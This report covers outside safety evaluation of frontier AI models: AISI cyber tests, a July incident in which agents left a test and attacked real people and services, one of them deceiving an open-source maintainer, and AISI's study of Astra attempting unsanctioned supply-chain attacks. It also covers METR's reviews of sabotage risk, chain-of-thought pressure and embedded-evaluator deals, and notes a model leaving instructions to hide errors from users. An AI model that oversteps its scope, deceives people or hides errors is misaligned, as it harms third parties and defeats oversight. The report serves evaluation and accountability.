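OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. AISI also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, and it has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These agreements give it much more access than an ordinary customer has. It had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and as a trusted partner it can switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. For GPT-6 Astra, it could also read the model's full chain of thought.

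Under a voluntary agreement, AISI can't demand a model, insist on more time with it or delay its release. A developer that dislikes the findings can launch anyway. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release and had too little time with Astra.

AISI's past publications are the easiest guide to what it may publish. It names the models, gives their success rates and describes its own mistakes. Its paper on Astra includes many extracts from the model's raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 30 extracts in their public report on the Hugging Face attack. The Astra paper came out 25 days after the launch, on September 28, so on launch day readers had only OpenAI's account of an earlier version of the test.

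### Ten attempts at a simulated network

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

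In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished AISI's test in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, so a measured rate that doubles in a month may not reflect rapid progress. The exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is the true rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

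| Model | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Fisher's exact test compares the two versions of Mythos Preview directly. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If the versions were equally good, those successes would be randomly distributed among the attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to place them. In 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, the April version gets three or fewer successes. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is just as likely, so the total probability, or p-value, is about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference isn't due to chance.

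These runs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the newer checkpoint was better at this test. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which makes large samples expensive.

Other evidence points to an improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had finished it before. If the April version also had ten attempts, the difference would give a p-value of about 0.21. Two results in the same direction are more convincing than one, but they are still not conclusive. Comparing the average number of steps completed would help more, because it accounts for how far the failed attempts got.

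In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The small sample matters less for this conclusion, because one success is enough to show that a model can do something. The test setting is a bigger limit, because the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI has since built harder networks. On December 1, it published results from one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. When one model always succeeds and another always fails, four runs of each are enough to give a p-value below 0.05. However, leaving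 out unfinished runs can overstate a model's success rate if it was struggling when they stopped.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as seeing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The Zero Energy results support that conclusion much better than the two Mythos results do. However, they come from a simulated network where nobody responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

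Press coverage also made the result sound more dramatic. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and 18 minutes and cost $50, figures that presumably describe its fastest run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

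### The runs of July 25 to 28

AISI's tests can also go wrong in the same way as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In late July, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, to compare an existing network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents left the test and used the live internet against real people or organisations, or used real outside services.

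| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that the outcome in several cases depended on somebody being careful.

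Unauthorised actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of Sol's, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The July figures are a poor guide to how often either model would take unauthorised actions again.

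AISI had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It told agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in other runs, where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

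These runs began four days after July 21, when OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI calls the evaluation routine, but neither its post nor OpenAI's account gives a planning date, so it is unclear whether AISI planned the runs before the disclosure. They were probably routine work planned earlier, because building a new simulated network normally takes more than four days, and a test designed in response to the attack is unlikely to have left internet access open without live monitoring.

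If so, AISI had four days to reconsider the setup. It also had a warning from its own research, having reported on July 21 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defined cheating as acting outside the permitted scope. It acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

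AISI noticed the problem faster than Anthropic had. Its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, and both had published accounts by the next day. However, AISI wasn't monitoring the agents as they worked, and general security monitoring caught the activity instead. AISI has since promised to monitor agents live and control internet access more tightly.

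AISI investigated its own failure, as the companies had investigated theirs. It said it intended METR to do an independent review and that they were still discussing the scope. In October, AISI (2026) published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and noted that Anthropic had done a separate analysis.

The incident could also affect AISI's future access. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it works with outside testers, including how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It has good reason to, since a company could be blamed for what its model does in someone else's test. But AISI needs some of those permissions to find the most dangerous things a model can do.

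### Astra's attacks in simulation

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI used what it had learned from the July incidents to design its next test of this behaviour. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by first corrupting software that the target relies on. Astra was told that it was doing a hacking exercise with a fixed target. AISI simulated the entire internet by having other AI models produce the results of every command Astra ran, so Astra could not reach a real system.

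An AI model wrote 100 scenarios for the test, and AISI ran each one five times. Most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise. Long-running agents often work from summaries like this. The instructions listed the networks that Astra was allowed to attack. The list did not include the internet, although an internet connection appeared to be available. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's cyber filters.

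Astra reached the most serious stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates for earlier models of 6.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and zero (GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios). The article describes these as completed attacks, but the count includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Longer runs might have produced higher rates, because some runs reached their limit while the model was stuck at an earlier stage.

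Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large over so many runs, though it could explain the two Mythos results. The choice of scenarios is a more serious concern. AISI had asked for situations likely to provoke the behaviour, and it studied ten more closely because they had provoked Astra most often in early testing. In one set of 50 runs on those ten, Astra attacked in 26. If the overall figure covers 500 runs and includes these, leaving them out would lower it only to about 27%. But all 100 scenarios were difficult hacking exercises, so the rate doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary work.

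AISI then added one line to the instructions for the same ten scenarios, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, or about 8%. Much of the problem therefore came from how Astra treated a gap in its instructions. But a model that attacks outsiders in 8% of such runs would still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with internet access.

Astra asked for permission first at least once in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios, and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is a good habit in a model that works with people, but it offers little protection if the model treats any reply as approval.

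### What OpenAI had already disclosed

OpenAI had presented Astra as an improvement in this respect. It describes Astra in the system card as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and says in its safety overview that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions while browsing or using a computer at work. In the launch announcement, OpenAI cited its own scope test, in which Astra's rate was 0%, far below Sol's.

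The system card disclosed AISI's findings on the first day. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out on September 4 that the card described outside tests in which Astra had attempted such attacks and created false identities. The launch announcement left this out, so someone who read only the announcement saw the 0% and not these findings.

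The results in the system card came from an earlier version of AISI's test, in which Astra could more easily detect that its surroundings were fake. For the September paper, AISI made the simulation more realistic and improved its methods for identifying when the model recognised it as fake. AISI used the new version to measure the rates for all three models, and also measured the effect of clearer instructions. The behaviour was already publicly known by September 28, but the new results were better evidence that Astra was worse than Sol in this setting.

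OpenAI's and AISI's tests rank the two models in opposite orders, and both results could be correct. A model might be more likely to cross a boundary when its instructions only imply it, which would fit the drop from 26 attacks to 4. Astra might also have recognised one test more readily than the other. Neither explanation supports OpenAI's broad claim that Astra is better at staying within its scope, because that appears to depend on the situation.

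The 29.2% does not estimate what the public product would do, because the test lacked safeguards and AISI thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. The figure is more relevant to laboratories that switch off the same safeguards for research, the conditions under which both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's own July incident happened. In an earlier post, OpenAI had already listed unauthorised action by the model itself, alongside misuse by people, among the risks it had to control.

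The effect of simulation is harder to account for. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real and sometimes used its doubts to justify an attack. It did this more often than the older models, which may explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier called real. Some of its doubts were also mistaken. In one run, it dismissed a string of characters as fake for being one character too short, when the string was the right length.

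AISI published the paper alongside a shorter account for general readers, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI considers past incidents a useful source of new tests, but they only help testers find behaviour that somebody has already seen. It calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

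On the day AISI published its Astra paper, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in the earlier model.

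This is the clearest case of a company's own safety test going against its commercial interest. OpenAI had a release date for a new model, Astra, and no outsider had the power to stop the release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded in August, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A Critical rating meant stronger safeguards before the model could go on sale.

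Developers' tests are therefore more than a formality. But OpenAI was under outside pressure when it made its decision about GPT-6.1, which followed the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's investigation, and the disclosure of the Medicare incident. Another incident would have hurt the company, so caution was partly in its own interest. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

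The decision also can't show how often developers release models despite worrying results. Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 from a newspaper. A company that finds a smaller problem, or judges the same problem acceptable, may never have to explain why it released the model.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI had separately found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

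Tests like these are especially useful when a developer tells the public little. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey. When the weights are public, the government testers can also publish an unwelcome result without losing access to the model. But they can start testing only when everyone else has the model too, and a developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

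Cooperation with a developer gives testers information they can't get from a model's weights alone. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built. After the release, they found two previously unknown security flaws and used them in an attack that worked about half the time. Testers who only have a model's weights can measure what it can do, but they can't examine the developer's monitoring, its internal use of the model or the safeguards on its own service.

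## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outsider has to see company records and question staff to examine a developer's monitoring or its internal use of a model. METR began doing this at Anthropic in August 2025, when it reviewed a draft risk report. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space and company laptops at Anthropic. OpenAI promised similar access, but the terms it agreed with outside assessors in November were much narrower.

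### A second opinion on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code for a future model to exploit or corrupting its successor's training data. Anthropic considered nine such routes for Claude Opus 4 and relied on three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

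METR checked this argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received an unredacted draft on August 20 and later a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also saw sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. To verify the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR interviewed only one before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

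The checklist led Anthropic to correct a mistake. It had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and anyone monitoring its reasoning will then miss the cheating. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders who tested only the finished product would have been unlikely to discover this.

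METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence. Opus 4 might have learned in training to recognise tests, or to avoid mentioning bad aims, without reasoning about it in writing, in which case a clean chain of thought would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found faults that researchers had planted in a model. METR gave these little weight because the faults were common and easy to trigger, whereas real misalignment might be rare or subtle. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, though that reason weakens as models become more capable.

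An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic's revisions and explanations had settled more than half of the original 23. METR also compared the public report with the full one and found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier and later models.

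The review was also limited because METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models, and much of the other evidence came from the company's own answers. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It again had an unredacted copy and other internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the first version generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. A machine-written summary by PulseAugur lists concerns that the model might recognise tests and that bad behaviour might go undetected, both of which METR had also raised about Opus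 4. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a different Anthropic report, on the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe very low and relied heavily on its survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The size alone is a serious problem. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, as many as 17% of all staff might think it could, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no.

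METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether the model could fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up AI research could contribute to the same danger long before it replaces researchers.

With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This is good evidence about the model but does little to justify Anthropic's decision to release it, because the company didn't have that evidence at the time. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR updated its review to cover them but still thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

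In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also rated automated research "low", but less confidently than before because its best task-based tests were no longer hard enough for the model. Pressure on the chain of thought had also come up again, and Mowshowitz devoted a section to it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog, thezvi.

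METR published its reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research on October 20 and November 5, according to its *Updates* page. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says a recent report on Anthropic, presumably the November review, made some researchers worry that AI systems might soon build more powerful successors by themselves.

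These reviews could only be as complete as the evidence Anthropic had gathered. When METR reviewed the two reports on Opus 4.6, in March and May, neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January break-in by an early version of the model. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

### The text METR removed for OpenAI

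METR did a narrower review for OpenAI in 2025, before the release of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because criminals could retrain such a model for their own purposes, OpenAI first trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether they would reach the High level in its safety framework.

METR saw a draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial with another model. OpenAI had asked only for improvements to the tests that it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

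METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations fully implemented. One of these concerned ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols and the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models.

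The remaining urgent recommendation was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it decided by weighing all the evidence together. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them with METR. It has since published several expert-based thresholds for biology in the Astra system card.

METR's original text on this recommendation mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the change in a footnote, adding that its conclusions were the same. Readers can't tell whether the differences were trivial or whether OpenAI removed criteria that were clearer than those it published.

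OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose, since researchers would be less willing to show outsiders early work if every change could become public. But it prevents a reviewer from showing how a company responded to criticism. Anthropic kept its checklist answers private too, but it let METR explain that one answer had been wrong and that Anthropic had corrected its report.

### Four levels of assurance

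Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers of an audit would know how much confidence to place in it. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
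| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports fit AAL-1. METR saw valuable internal evidence, but it assessed specific claims about specific models and relied on Anthropic for most of its facts. Its gpt-oss review is at the bottom of that level or below it, because METR examined only the method and OpenAI tightly limited what METR could recommend.

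To reach AAL-2, auditors need to look for evidence themselves as well as ask for it. They also need to examine how the company works, including what it does with unreleased models.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. His first step was to bring independent evaluators into the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

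Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic worries about leaks of its model designs because METR also works with its competitors, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

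Anthropic cannot block METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. This is a significant concession, given that Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted substantial control over what evaluators published. But if an important finding depends on a training detail that Anthropic regards as a trade secret, METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it.

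According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the agreement also has Anthropic encourage its employees to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The researchers can therefore hear about problems they didn't know to ask about. In return, they can't share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

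METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier.** Evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
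- **Third tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights to those in the second tier, with access close to an employee's.

METR's access at Anthropic is good enough for AAL-2 because the team can look for evidence itself and assess the company's practices as well as its models. METR's work could still fall short of AAL-2 if the team examines only a few of the company's risks. AAL-3 would require much broader coverage. AAL-4 requires ruling out deliberate deception, which METR could not do while some information remains off limits. SecureBio's access is closer to AAL-1.

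### Apollo's case for examining training

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model after training, shortly before release. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports the objection that testing at this stage is too late to detect misaligned behaviour or to monitor risky uses inside the company. Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine training as well, including earlier checkpoints.

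Part of the case for putting outside evaluators inside these companies is that developers use models internally before releasing them, and some models never go on sale, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfect test of OpenAI's next product would not have covered that model. In January 2025, METR had made a similar argument against relying on pre-release tests.

Apollo Research (2026) also argued in May that evaluators need to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It doubts that tests of the final version can be trusted on their own, because a deceptive model may recognise that it is being tested. Training records can show which behaviour the company rewarded, and whether a problem disappeared during training or only became harder to see.

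OpenAI has found at least one problem of this kind. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. A tester with access only to the finished model might never have seen them.

Some faults in early checkpoints disappear with further training, so they may be weak evidence about the product, but they still matter if the company used those checkpoints internally. The greater obstacle is commercial secrecy. Apollo Research suggests that an outside evaluator could inspect the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. It also argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group could develop those skills by working with several companies.

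If the public sees an evaluator's conclusion but not the evidence, it still has to take someone's word for the result. That is better than relying on the developer's word if the evaluator has less to gain from the model's release, though Apollo benefits from demand for this kind of work. Readers also need to know what the evaluator was unable to examine.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating with outside evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public in early October, and Korbak and Balesni linked theirs to contact with evaluators.

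Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

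Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups would now fear for their jobs.

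In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that it had fired the three for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter mentioned. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

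The two accounts may partly describe the same events. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered confidential, OpenAI could call that mishandling information, while he could call it doing his job. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what he shared. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say it never gave them the details.

The three had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Whatever OpenAI's motive for the dismissals, an engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator, and may decide to say very little.

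### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and separately assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

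Apollo has published its terms in some detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement at length, and UA.News describes the limits on access. Together they allow a comparison between Apollo's position at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except customer data, privileged legal material and model design | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to the agreed questions; OpenAI can withhold some for technical, security or commercial reasons |
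| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models subverting human control, for specified models and periods |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Payment | No fee reported; Anthropic says evaluators should have no stake in it and not depend on it financially | No fee reported |
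| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can publicly dispute cuts | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; extra conditions on anything Apollo learns from staff |

Those extra conditions could keep important information private. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs for that week, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

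The rule has a fair purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every remark in a meeting. But it works worst for problems that left no record, which are the ones an evaluator needs staff to reveal. Asking OpenAI to confirm a statement may also reveal who made it, especially if only a few authorised employees could have known. After the October dismissals, staff may not want to take that risk. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

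Boise State Public Radio reports other criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

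Korbak called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the promise. He noted that OpenAI had linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned Altman's pledge. The terms support this criticism because they let evaluators discuss company business only with approved colleagues and only on four subjects, which is less access than an ordinary employee has. OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase.

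Apollo and METR have some of the access that AAL-2 requires on the assurance scale, since both can examine unreleased models and training records. METR can also set its own priorities within the run it is assessing. But OpenAI chose narrow subjects, and neither assessment covers the whole company, so both are closer to AAL-1. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests also fits AAL-1. Goodfire's work is harder to place because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire will publish some findings, but this is closer to contract research than to an audit.

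### Team size, money and continued access

Anthropic compared METR to the resident examiners at large banks, while admitting that the comparison was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

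The volume of records supports Krell's argument. Apollo's six researchers will have about 104 working weeks between them over four months. If they did nothing but read, at one million tokens each per week, they would get through about 104 million tokens. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, so this might cover only a few dozen of them. Evaluators will have to use AI to read most of the material, which carries the same risk of error that METR and Redwood faced when they used Sol.

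A small team can still make important discoveries if it chooses its questions well. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about training that affected its whole argument about monitoring. Anthropic also can't predict everything an evaluator with broad access will examine, so staff have a reason to keep all their records in order. But a subject isn't necessarily safe just because six people didn't mention it. Evaluators' reports would be more useful if they listed what the team examined, what it sampled and what it did not reach.

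Money is less of a problem for METR than it was. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The free computing credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation are worth less than 0.6% of that. Other evaluators may depend more on developers. Mowshowitz mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

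Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay for audits so that auditors don't depend on the companies they examine.

Evaluators would still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator's examiners. METR now works inside both companies and has agreed to investigate incidents at both. This gives it a rare chance to compare them and makes it less dependent on either one. But a mistake in METR's methods could affect what the public knows about both companies, and few other groups have the staff or experience to replace it.

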